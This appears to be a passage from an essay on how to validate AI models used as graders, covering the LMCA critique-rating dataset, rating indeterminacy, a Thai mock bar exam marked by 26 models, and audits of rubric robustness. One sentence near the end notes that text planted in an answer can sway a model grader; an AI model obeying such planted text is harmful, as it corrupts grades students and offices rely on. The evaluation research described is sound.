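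Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. Bob could object that our moral intuitions depend on more than consequences, or that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of well-being. Alice's supporters and opponents can agree that the first objection is more central, and that the second is harder to dispute but matters little if she has limited her claim to finite cases.

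### Positions, critiques and seven ratings

Each item in the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset has a position, a critique of it, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique from 0 to 1. The September 2025 version contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five colleagues each rated fewer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026.

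Centrality measures how much a position would weaken if the claims under attack were false. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true and that either would make Z true, so Z is 75 percent likely. If X is false, the chance of Z falls by a third, to 50 percent, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3.

Strength measures how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. Multiplying strength by centrality gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Raters often disagree about strength and centrality when they score each separately. If a critique shows that a voting system fails an unimportant test, one rater may call it a strong attack on a minor claim and another a weak attack on a major one, but both raters' products are low.

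Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. Clarity is how well a reader can work out its meaning after some effort, and dead weight is the proportion that contributes nothing to the argument. A "single issue" rating records whether the critique keeps to one objection. For the overall rating, the rater multiplies strength by centrality, then adjusts for insight, clarity, errors and dead weight.

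### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

Critique A objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because Aunt Dahlia can believe that Bertie ought to do something whether or not he ought to do it. Critique B objects that the second premise is the moral one, because it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The table shows Cooper's ratings of both critiques and the ratings of critique A by Claude Opus 4, a language model.

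| Rating | Critique A, Cooper | Critique A, Claude Opus 4 | Critique B, Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Correctness | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Two other experts gave critique A overall scores of 0 and 0.05, and critique B 0.95 and 1. The proposal works well here because someone who thinks moral conclusions can follow from descriptive premises can still see that critique A fails.

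### Three ways to score a model

Cooper and colleagues score a model by how closely its ratings match an expert's. Their weighted loss for one critique, where Δ is the difference between the expert's rating and the model's, is

0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss is 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.5 |Δ clarity|, because the other ratings mean little when she can't understand it. A perfect match gives a loss of 0. For critique A, Claude Opus 4's loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

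The 2026 version uses a simpler score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Unlike the weighted loss, it doesn't penalise a model for rating every critique too high by the same amount.

The "average of the experts" is often one expert's rating. There are 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, so at most 679 critiques have more than one rater. At least 782, more than half, have only one, and that rater is nearly always Cooper.

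Since the ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge wouldn't match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that such a judge would score about 85 on the 2026 version, a correlation of .85. The best models were still well below that in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, on an index that weights LMCA at 60 percent and two other benchmarks at 20 percent each. Its LMCA score was therefore at least 56, which assumes full marks on the other two, since (73.6 − 40)/0.6 = 56. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

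A third measure is how often a model misranks two critiques of the same position, with more weight given to pairs the expert rated further apart. On the 2025 version, GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, while random guessing gave 0.173. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports errors of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.100 for the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B. Those figures come from a small test, so they may not be comparable with the 2025 ones.

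### What discussion does to the ratings

The experts first rate a critique without seeing each other's ratings. If their ratings differ widely, they discuss why, and anyone who has overlooked something, such as another way to read the position, can add a new rating. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced a release drawn from just over 1,000 rated critiques, points out that users can see how much discussion changed the ratings, because the old ones stay on record.

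For the 2025 version, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements in meetings, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. The experts' average losses against the final mean ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169.

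After so much discussion, the final ratings are no longer independent, so averaging them can't cancel a mistake that one expert has talked the others into. The low final losses therefore show that these experts can come to agree, but are much weaker evidence that the experts are right.

Comparisons with Cooper's first ratings avoid part of this problem, because she gave them before any discussion. On the 209 critiques that she and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's loss against those ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other experts also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did.

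Cooper rechecked most of her ratings of the 52 critiques before she saw any other person's ratings, though she had ratings from the best model graders. Her loss against the final mean fell from 0.123 to 0.077, so discussion may not have been the main reason her ratings moved. Much of the original gap may have come from an incomplete first search, which would fit the third view. But the final mean includes her own ratings, and she may have persuaded the others in the meetings, so the comparison probably overstates how much rechecking improved her ratings.

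In the rest of the dataset, Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best model graders. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but it will miss any mistake that she and the models share. It also probably makes the models look better, because her corrections can only remove disagreements with them.

### Do raters mark down the other side?

An expert might give low ratings to critiques of her own views. Cooper and colleagues think differing views of the conclusion caused much less of the disagreement in their ratings than differing interpretations of the texts. They also report that they agreed on the strength of one critique while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was correct. This is encouraging, but it is their own account of their ratings, and they accept that other raters might have produced a different result.

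After the meetings, the experts still disagreed widely about three of the 52 critiques. One attacks the position that only interference by others can make people less free, and that poverty therefore doesn't. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, and the other three experts gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

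The experts disagreed about how intuitive the comparison is. Someone who already believes that only interference limits freedom will probably find it less intuitive and rate it lower, without any conscious bias. It is hard to say whether she is being partisan, since her intuitions may be why she holds that view.

Researchers could test for partisanship by recording raters' views before having people on both sides rate the same critiques. If utilitarians rated critiques of utilitarianism 0.2 lower than their opponents did, and the gap reversed for critiques of a rival theory, the ratings would depend on the raters' side. One person's ratings can't show this, because someone who gives low ratings to critiques of her own view may be biased, or she may hold the view because the critiques of it are weak.

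### Correctness without taking sides

Under the rubric, a rater who can't settle whether a claim is true uses her credence, meaning how likely she thinks it is. A believer and an atheist who both follow the rubric perfectly should therefore give different correctness ratings to a critique that rests on the claim that God exists.

The rater's views still affect the score, even though correctness has a weight of only a tenth in the loss and the correlation uses only the overall rating. She also has to judge how far the critique refutes its target, and if the critique simply asserts that God exists, she can't judge this without some view of whether God exists.

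A grader who checks only whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, avoids taking sides but must give full marks to valid arguments from absurd premises. If she also judges whether the premises are plausible, she is taking sides again, though usually on smaller and less contested questions. People who disagree about utilitarianism may well agree about what it implies in a particular case. They have less common ground when a premise is as controversial as the conclusion.

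Another item shows that raters need to know how much of the existing debate to take into account. The position is that selecting a deaf embryo in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on a person-affecting view, roughly that an act isn't wrong if it makes nobody worse off. Many people find this view compelling at first, but philosophers know serious objections to it. A rater who considers only the first impression will rate the critique higher than one who also considers those objections. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two, but didn't always agree on how much weight to give each.

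The rubric settles some of these questions by convention. For example, a critique gets a very low rating if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. The rule is workable, but another rubric could just as reasonably give half credit, so some of the agreement between raters may come from the rule.

The same team separates out contested questions in a related benchmark on decision theory. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes on which decision theorists disagree, and only the 407 count towards a model's accuracy. The team can't divide LMCA as cleanly, because a single critique can contain both a logical point and a contested premise.

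### Good judgement or a shared outlook

A model whose ratings correlate highly with the experts' may judge arguments well, or it may share the outlook of the few colleagues who wrote the rubric and discussed their ratings at length. Other researchers already rely on LMCA scores. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* mentions that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used LMCA in its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA among their checks for side effects of training models to avoid risk.

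A model can also do well by recognising who wrote a critique. In the 2025 version, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a relevant experiment in which researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on the expert ratings and tested it on critiques it had not seen. In one test set, 58 model-written critiques had expert ratings of 0.1 or less. The untrained model rated 29 percent of these at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model rated none that high.

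The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it can't have relied only on the original wording. But a model that had learned which conclusions these experts favour would also have kept its advantage, because rewording a critique doesn't change its conclusion.

There is some evidence of real judgement. Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia is a mistake whatever your view of ethics. On the 2025 version, newer and larger models generally matched Cooper's ratings better than older and smaller ones, though a more capable model may also be better at guessing what a particular expert would say.

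A second panel with different philosophical views would help distinguish between the two explanations. If a model's ratings agree with the first panel's but not the second's, they probably reflect the first panel's outlook. If the model does well on the critiques that both panels rate alike, its ratings are more likely to reflect the quality of the arguments. Where the panels differ, keeping both sets of ratings, as perspectivists recommend, would be better than averaging them.

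### What remains in dispute

Grading the argument removes one reason for the gap between the lottery student's 3 and 11, because an examiner can no longer fail her just for concluding that there was a contract. LMCA suggests that experts who start with different ratings can often agree once they have read carefully and compared reasons. Such agreement supports the single-verdict view for many individual critiques, though the disputed comparison about freedom may well have a range of defensible ratings.

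An exam script is harder to grade than a critique of one position because it contains several arguments, and examiners who agree about each of them can still disagree about how much each should count. Examiners also have less time than the experts, who spent about nine minutes per critique in meetings, on top of the time they took to rate it. At that rate, two hundred scripts would require 30 hours of meetings even if each contained only one argument.

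People can agree completely about the arguments and still leave the conclusion open. Two philosophers may agree that utilitarianism and its main rival each face a strong objection but disagree about which theory is better. A student can get a fair mark without anyone settling such a question. But if B asks a lawyer whether A owes him the lottery winnings, he needs to know whether there was a contract, and he can't learn that from a high mark for the lawyer's reasoning.

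## Validating a model grader when several ratings are right

The experts who rated philosophical critiques had no answer key, so they tested models by how closely the models' ratings matched their own. An exam office that wants a model to mark scripts like the lottery student's has no answer key either, and its examiners' marks are the best comparison it has.

Under the usual procedure, the office reduces the examiners' ratings of each script to a gold label and picks the model that matches the most labels. Evaluators often report the share of labels matched as a plain percentage. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 model graders for *Reliability without Validity*, criticise this practice because a percentage ignores chance agreement. If 90 percent of the labels are passes, a model that passes every script matches 90 percent of them, but its kappa,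 which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but still compares the model's rating with a single label per script. If a script has two right ratings, the model can give one and be counted wrong when the label is the other.

### What a single tick hides

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating indeterminate when the instructions allow more than one right answer. (This is the final version of their paper on gold labels, with a new title.) They compare forced choice, where a rater ticks exactly one option, with response sets, where a rater ticks every option she considers reasonable.

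Suppose raters have to say whether a chatbot's reply is offensive. Thirty percent think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 percent think only "no" is, and 50 percent think both are. If raters in the last group can choose only one answer, they choose "no" four times in five, perhaps because they don't like to accuse anyone.

| What the rater finds reasonable | Share of raters | Ticks if those who accept both lean to "no" | Ticks if they lean to "yes" |
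|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 30% | 30% yes | 30% yes |
| Only "no" | 20% | 20% no | 20% no |
| Both | 50% | 10% yes, 40% no | 40% yes, 10% no |
| All raters | 100% | 40% yes, 60% no | 70% yes, 30% no |

In the third column the gold label is "no", although 80 percent of the raters accept "yes" and 70 percent accept "no". If the raters who accept both ticked "yes" four times in five instead, the label would change to "yes", even though no rater had changed her mind about which answers are reasonable.

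A small difference in the instructions could cause this. An office that tells raters "if in doubt, tick yes" may get different gold labels from one that gives no such instruction, and may then choose a different model.

### Views, slips and habits

Guerdan and colleagues describe what happens between a rater's view and her tick in one equation:

O = F(Eθ)

θ (theta) lists the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought. In the example it is 0.3 for only "yes", 0.2 for only "no" and 0.5 for both.

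E, for error, is a matrix that gives the probability that a rater who would hold a given set after careful thought reports that set or a different one. If no rater makes a mistake, Eθ equals θ. If one in ten of the raters who would accept both answers overlooks the case for "no", a tenth of the third group's 0.5, or 0.05, moves to the first group, and Eθ is 0.35, 0.2 and 0.45.

F, for forced choice, is another grid. It gives the probability that a rater who reports a certain set ticks each option. A rater who accepts only "yes" ticks "yes" with probability 1. A rater who accepts both options ticks "yes" with probability 0.2 in the first version of the example and 0.8 in the second.

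O is the resulting share of ticks for each option. Without slips, the first version gives 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 for "yes" and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for "no". With the slips, "yes" gets 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.44.

An office that uses forced choice sees only O and can't recover the raters' views from it. If 40 percent of raters accepted only "yes" and 60 percent accepted only "no", the ticks would again be 40 and 60 percent, but only 40 percent of raters would accept "yes", half as many as before. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, their views can be recovered from the ticks only if the task is fully specified, which means that each view a rater might hold has its own option. For the chatbot's reply, adding a clearly defined third option for "both are reasonable" would fully specify the task.

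The equation is useful because it separates mistakes from forced choices, which look alike in a table of marks. If a rater skipped a page, the rating belongs in E, and more care would help. F is for ratings by someone who thought both answers reasonable and had to pick one, which more care would not change.

But θ can contain stable prejudices, such as a dislike of untidy handwriting, as well as legitimate views.

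### How the better model loses

Suppose two models rate the chatbot's reply. Model P marks only "no" as reasonable and picks it. Model Q marks both answers as reasonable, as half the raters do, but picks "yes" when it has to choose one. P is right and Q is wrong when scored against the gold label "no".

Guerdan and colleagues would instead compare the share of raters who accept each option with the model's acceptance of it, and add up the squared differences. The raters' shares are 0.8 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no". P's values are 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no", and Q's are 1 for both.

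P: (0.8 − 0)² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.73

Q: (0.8 − 1)² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.13

Lower is better, so Q clearly beats P. The difference matters if, for example, a company wants to remove any reply that at least half of people think could reasonably be called offensive. The company should remove this one, but would leave it up if it relied on P.

To see how often this happens, Guerdan and colleagues ran nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or agrees with its source. They had each model rate every item repeatedly, in both formats. The models turned out to have very different habits. When some models called a summary not fluent, they would also have accepted "fluent" about 10 percent of the time, while for others the figure was 53 percent. (For the raters in the first version of the example it is two thirds, since 40 of the 60 percent who tick "no" also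 accept "yes".)

The researchers then used each agreement statistic to choose a model and tested that model on two tasks: filtering outputs and estimating how many outputs have a certain property. Models chosen with forced-choice ratings did up to 31 percent worse than models chosen with response sets. On the fluency task, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on one statistic, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

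The 31 percent is the worst result, not a typical one, and on some tasks the usual procedure picked the right model anyway. The figure also depends on an assumption about which other options the raters would have accepted, because the datasets recorded only the ones they ticked. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values for this, based on their measurements of the models. If people who tick "no" rarely find "yes" reasonable too, the loss is likely to be smaller. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. The argument that raters' views can't be worked out from ticks alone still holds, because it is a matter of arithmetic.

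Someone who believes in a single correct verdict may object that response sets don't distinguish a rater who thinks both answers are right from one who thinks only one is right but can't tell which. In the second case, a model that always picks the right answer would be better than the raters, yet it would score worse than a model that reproduces their uncertainty. The office can reduce this problem by also asking each rater which option she thinks has the best support. If nearly everyone who accepts both prefers the same option and gives the same reason, there may well be a best rating, and the office should examine that reason before it treats the item as indeterminate.

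### Three examiners and 26 models

Akarajaradwong and colleagues' Thai study shows what kind of model grader an office is likely to get when its examiners interpret the standard differently, although it didn't collect response sets.

In early 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues held a mock bar exam for 42 law students and practitioners, with three essay questions on commercial law. The researchers had eight language models answer the same questions and mixed their answers in with the others, without telling the examiners. The examiners had written the questions and official answers themselves, so no model could have found them online. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question. All three also marked every answer from five of the participants, so 15 answers have three sets of marks. The examiners didn't agree on a common approach first, because the researchers wanted to see the differences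 that would carry over into a benchmark if it relied on one expert.

Twenty-six models then marked the same 15 answers. The examiners had an alpha of .36, while the three main models had an alpha of .77. The gap came from the question about the director's authority, where three of the five answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section.

| Grader | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
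|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the other 12 answers, Examiner A averaged 5.5 and her colleagues 6.25 and 6.1, but on these three the gap is more than five points, so harsh marking alone doesn't explain it. Without these three answers, alpha is .73 for the examiners and .79 for the models.

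An office could raise its panel's alpha by dismissing the examiner whose ratings differ most from the others'. Replacing her with Claude 4.6 Opus raises alpha from .36 to .72. Of the three-member panels that Akarajaradwong and colleagues could form from the examiners and the three models, every panel with her had an alpha of .49 or less, and every panel without her had at least .63. But she may be the only examiner who read the regulation correctly.

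### What the models agreed on

Akarajaradwong and colleagues sort the 26 models by their average mark for the three disputed answers. An average of 3 or less counts as agreeing with Examiner A, and 5 or more as agreeing with B and C. By this rule, 22 models agree with B and C, three fall in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano agrees with A. But Nano gave one of the answers 5.5, so it didn't apply A's reading consistently.

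The rule somewhat overstates how closely the models followed the majority. B's and C's marks for these answers range from 6 to 8, and only 16 of the 26 models averaged in that range. Claude 4.6 Opus is one of them, with an average of exactly 6, but two of its three marks were 5.5. The regulation gives a right answer 5 to 6 points if the reasoning is "acceptable", and seven of the nine marks from the three main models are in that range. These models may therefore have applied their own interpretation, in which a missing section weakens the reasoning but leaves it acceptable. All nine of their justifications mention the missing section, so they hadn't overlooked it.

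Whichever reading the models followed, none reproduced A's. Choosing a model by its agreement with the examiners would make one that did even harder to find. The examiners' mean marks for the three answers are 5.3, 5 and 4.8. A model that gave exactly A's marks would miss these means by 3.7 points on average, and one that gave exactly B's would miss them by 1.6, while Claude misses them by 0.9. The office would therefore reject a model that shared A's reading, and would prefer one whose marks lie between the two camps to one that shared either camp's view.

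Choosing a more capable model doesn't seem to help either. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 out of 30 when they took the exam themselves, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but all three sided with B and C as graders. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that models that score lower on the exam may side with B and C more strongly, but the evidence is very thin. The correlation across eight models is only −.34. It strengthens to −.90 when one model is excluded, but they chose that model after seeing the results.

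The study is small. Its main finding rests on three answers to one question, and the minority reading comes from a single examiner. The additional 23 models marked each answer only once, and those marks may not be typical, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that model graders' scores for the same text vary a good deal between runs. Claude 4.6 Opus also wrote one of the five sets of answers, so it marked some of its own work. We can't conclude from this study that models generally miss minority readings, but it gives an office good reason not to treat close agreement among models as evidence that they cover its examiners' readings.

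Because each examiner gave only one mark, we also can't tell whether they would have accepted each other's marks. If A would accept only a mark for "unusable" reasoning, and B and C only one for "good" reasoning, they disagree about the regulation and need a ruling. If all three think the regulation allows anything from 1 to 8, they agree about it and differ only in their marking habits.

### Could the model replace an examiner?

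In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test, which needs no gold label. It checks whether a model could replace one of the human raters in a group of at least three.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how closely that rater and the model each match the remaining raters. Suppose Anna and Ben pass a script, Carl fails it and the model passes it. With Carl left out, the model wins because it agrees with both remaining raters and Carl agrees with neither. With Anna left out, she and the model both agree with Ben and disagree with Carl, so they tie, which counts as a win for both.

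After doing this for every script, the evaluator knows how often the model did at least as well as each rater and how often that rater did at least as well as the model. Because the model is cheaper, its figure may be lower than the rater's by a set allowance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror suggest 20 percentage points if the raters are experts and 10 if they are crowd workers. Suppose the model does at least as well as Anna on 75 percent of the scripts and she does at least as well as the model on 80 percent. With an allowance of 20 points, the model needs more than 60 percent, so it beats Anna, provided that a statistical test shows luck is an unlikely explanation. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

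This improves on the usual procedure in two ways. First, it judges the model's agreement with the examiners against the examiners' agreement with each other. Agreement of 70 percent may be as good as the examiners themselves manage, even though it sounds poor. Second, it compares the model with individual examiners, so the model doesn't gain an advantage from being compared with a majority vote, which is steadier than any one examiner.

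The allowance is harder to accept in an exam than in labelling research data, because the students bear any additional mistakes while the office saves the money.

The test also shares a weakness with gold labels, as the Thai marks show. Fifteen answers are too few for a proper test, but we can still count how often Claude 4.6 Opus comes closer to the remaining two examiners than the one left out. Measured by squared distance, it is closer in 21 of the 45 comparisons, further away in 12 and tied in 12. On the three disputed answers, it is closer in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in the other two. On the other 12 answers, it is closer in 14 comparisons and further away in 12, so it has almost no advantage there.

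Claude does best where the examiners disagree about the standard. For the first answer, with B left out, the remaining marks are A's 1 and C's 8. Claude's 5.5 is closer to their midpoint, 4.5, than B's 7, so Claude beats B, who had a definite view and applied it. A model can pass the test partly by taking neither side in a dispute. When an examiner loses to the model, the test also doesn't show whether the examiner made mistakes or held a minority view.

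An office can still use the test, but it should run it separately on disputed and undisputed scripts. Where the rating scale has only a few options, it could also ask graders to mark every rating they consider defensible, then compare those sets instead of single ratings.

### A procedure for an exam office

Before the office tests any model, at least three examiners should mark a small pilot batch. The office can then sort their disagreements and write any rulings on the standard into the instructions. If it decides that two treatments are equally acceptable, it should say so and tell graders what to do when they face the choice.

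The test should use scripts that the examiners haven't discussed. A random sample may contain very few difficult ones, so the office should add scripts near the pass mark and scripts with unusual solutions, and report the results for these separately. Otherwise a model could do badly on all of them and still have an excellent average.

Without seeing anyone else's marks, each examiner then gives the lowest and highest marks she would accept from a colleague for each script, and says which mark she thinks the script best supports and why. The range serves as a response set. The German scale has 190 possible ranges, too many for tick boxes. An examiner who accepts anything from 8 to 14 may still have good reasons for preferring a 12, and an office that believes each script has a best mark will want to know them.

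If examiners are short of time, the office can ask for ranges on some scripts and single marks on the rest. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to choose a model almost as well as with response sets for every item. Their method covers ratings with a fixed list of options, and assumes that raters who accept the same options are all equally likely to pick any given one. That assumption is doubtful for marks out of 18, because a generous examiner will probably choose a mark near the top of her range and a strict one a mark near the bottom. So each examiner should give ranges for some of the scripts.

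A few scripts should also go back to the same examiners some weeks later, to give an estimate of how inconsistent each examiner is. The model should answer the same two questions as the examiners, in several separate runs.

The best statistic depends on the rating. For "pass" and "fail", or a short list of levels, the squared difference between acceptance shares, summed over the ratings, works well. Suppose 90 percent of the examiners would accept a pass for a script and 40 percent would accept a fail. If the model accepts a pass in all ten runs and a fail in six, the result is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.05. The office averages this over all the scripts, and can judge whether the average is good by computing the same figure for each examiner against her colleagues. That comparison should use a single run of the model, because an average of ten runs has an unfair advantage over an examiner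 who marked once.

For marks on a long scale, the office can count how often the model gives a mark that most of the examiners would accept. A model that always gave the highest acceptable mark would score 100 percent on this measure, but it would give students higher marks than human examiners would. The office therefore also needs the average difference between the model's marks and the ones the examiners thought best.

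Some offices will have only old marks, one per examiner. They can still compare the spread of human ratings with the spread of the model's ratings over several runs. Guerdan and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence often works best for this. It is the sum of h × ln(h/m) over all the options, where h is the share of human ratings for an option and m is the model's share. If 40 percent of examiners pass a script and 60 percent fail it, a model that passes it in 45 percent of its runs has a divergence of about 0.005, while a model that passes it in 5 percent has a divergence of about 0.56. Both models usually fail the script, so both match the gold label, but the second rarely gives the verdict that two in five examiners reached. The divergence still can't show which verdicts the examiners would have accepted.

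The office should publish more than one overall figure.

| What to report | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| How many examiners marked each script, and the exact question they answered | Whether the ratings are single ticks or everything the examiner would accept |
| The share of scripts on which some examiners' ranges don't overlap | How often examiners disagree about more than the choice within a range |
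| Every grader's marks on those scripts | Whose reading the model follows, if anyone's |
| How often the model's mark is acceptable to most examiners, with a margin of error | How well it does on ordinary scripts |
| The average difference from the marks the examiners thought best | Whether the model is lenient or strict |
| How much the model's mark varies between runs | How much depends on luck |
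| How many students would pass with one kind of grader and fail with the other | What the differences mean for students |

Someone should also look at the model's individual marks and read some of its reasons, because an average may not reveal problems with either. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so it was in effect sorting them into two groups. GPT-5.4 Mini's marks for the disputed answers were close to B's and C's, but its justifications repeatedly described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, then as good because the conclusion was right.

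Where the examiners' ranges don't overlap, the office cannot use any statistic to choose a model. It has to either rule on the standard or give those scripts to people and accept that the mark will depend on who reads them. If the Bar Council ruled that a missing section makes the reasoning unusable, the three disputed answers should get at most 1. None of the 26 models marked all three that low. The Council would then have to add the ruling to the models' instructions and retest the models.

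## Auditing rubrics and model graders, and training on their scores

A model grader may mark thousands of scripts that no examiner reads. The exam office can hide some pre-marked scripts among them, as English exam boards do, but those marks may be wrong too. For some audits, the auditor doesn't need a correct mark and only has to know which way the mark should move when a script is changed. It may be unclear whether the lottery student deserves a 9 or an 11, but if someone deletes her answer to the main objection, her mark should fall, and it certainly shouldn't rise.

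### Damaging answers on purpose

In *RubricRobustness* (ICML 2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers that a model had already graded and checked how the scores changed. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted others, or padded the answers with irrelevant text. They did this on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general questions.

Reversing sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in a 0-to-1 score as the share of reversed sentences goes from none to all, reversing one sentence in five lowers the score by about 8 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 11 on WildBench. Padding lowered scores much less. It often had to affect more than 35 percent of the sentences before the score fell by 25 percent.

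A rubric that gives points only for what an answer contains will score a padded answer the same as the unpadded version, even if the model applies the rubric perfectly, because padding leaves every correct statement in place. Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is for. Padding makes advice harder for a patient to find, but English literature examiners couldn't agree on whether to deduct marks for irrelevant passages. An office should decide whether padding ought to lower the score before it runs the test, because otherwise it can't say what a good result would be.

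An auditor can also leave the answer unchanged and reverse a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with answers by two open models, Gemma and Llama. The grader reversed its verdict as expected in only 16.8 percent of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2 percent for Llama's. How bad these results are depends on how exact the reversals were. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor", so a good grader would give the same verdict both times. The researchers checked by hand that the reversals kept their intended meaning. A stricter audit would use only exact negations, such as "doesn't recommend seeing a doctor".

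Other changes should make no difference to the mark. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), swapping random words in the answers for synonyms made the model grade worse. This test needs care in law, where replacing "contract" with "promise" can ruin a good answer. The system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns the rubric into a fixed specification before grading starts, and it did about equally well when researchers reworded the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. Text planted in an answer can also sway a model grader, as *RubricReviewer* (2026) found with scientific papers.

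### Marking the same work again

The office can have the model grade each script several times. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* ran the model ten times per answer, kept only the grades on which the runs agreed, which were more reliable, and left the rest for people or a stronger model. Repeated grading catches grades that change from run to run, but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

Repeated grading matters more when the work is long. Even the best models give noisy verdicts when they check a research report or code by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) against a rubric. Taking a majority vote over several runs helps, but each extra run helps less than the last.

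Grading with a second model can show whether a conclusion depends on the grader. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had two models grade the reports that three AI research systems wrote on 65 questions. Both graders put Gemini's system first and OpenAI's second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them .692 and .620, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash gave them .810 and .771, a gap that chance could easily explain. Someone who had used only Claude would have been too confident that Gemini's system was better.

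Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, give a good example of what regrading can find. They ran exams by typed chat in a small university course on AI. One model interviewed the student while another, hidden from her, tracked her progress against a rubric and graded her. Students earned full credit on a criterion only if they volunteered the knowledge, and partial credit if the interviewer had to draw it out with specific questions.

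The deployed grader gave 20 of 40 attempts the top grade, "Excellent". After the semester, a model from another company read the transcripts without seeing those grades and gave the top grade to 2. The two graders gave the same grade to 35 percent of the attempts.

The difference came mostly from how the original model graded during the exam, rather than from one model being stricter than the other. To check this, Challen and Zilles had the original model regrade the finished transcripts as well. Its new grades exactly matched the other company's model 65 percent of the time, but matched its own earlier grades only about a third of the time. During the exam it had updated its assessment after every message, and by the end it wasn't discounting enough for the hints the student had received.

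The regrading alone doesn't prove that the deployed grader was too lenient. When the two authors graded ten transcripts, they gave the same grade to six, and one of them was more generous than either regrading model. On one transcript they were two grades apart, partly because one averaged the parts of the exam and the other followed the stated policy of grading by the weakest part.

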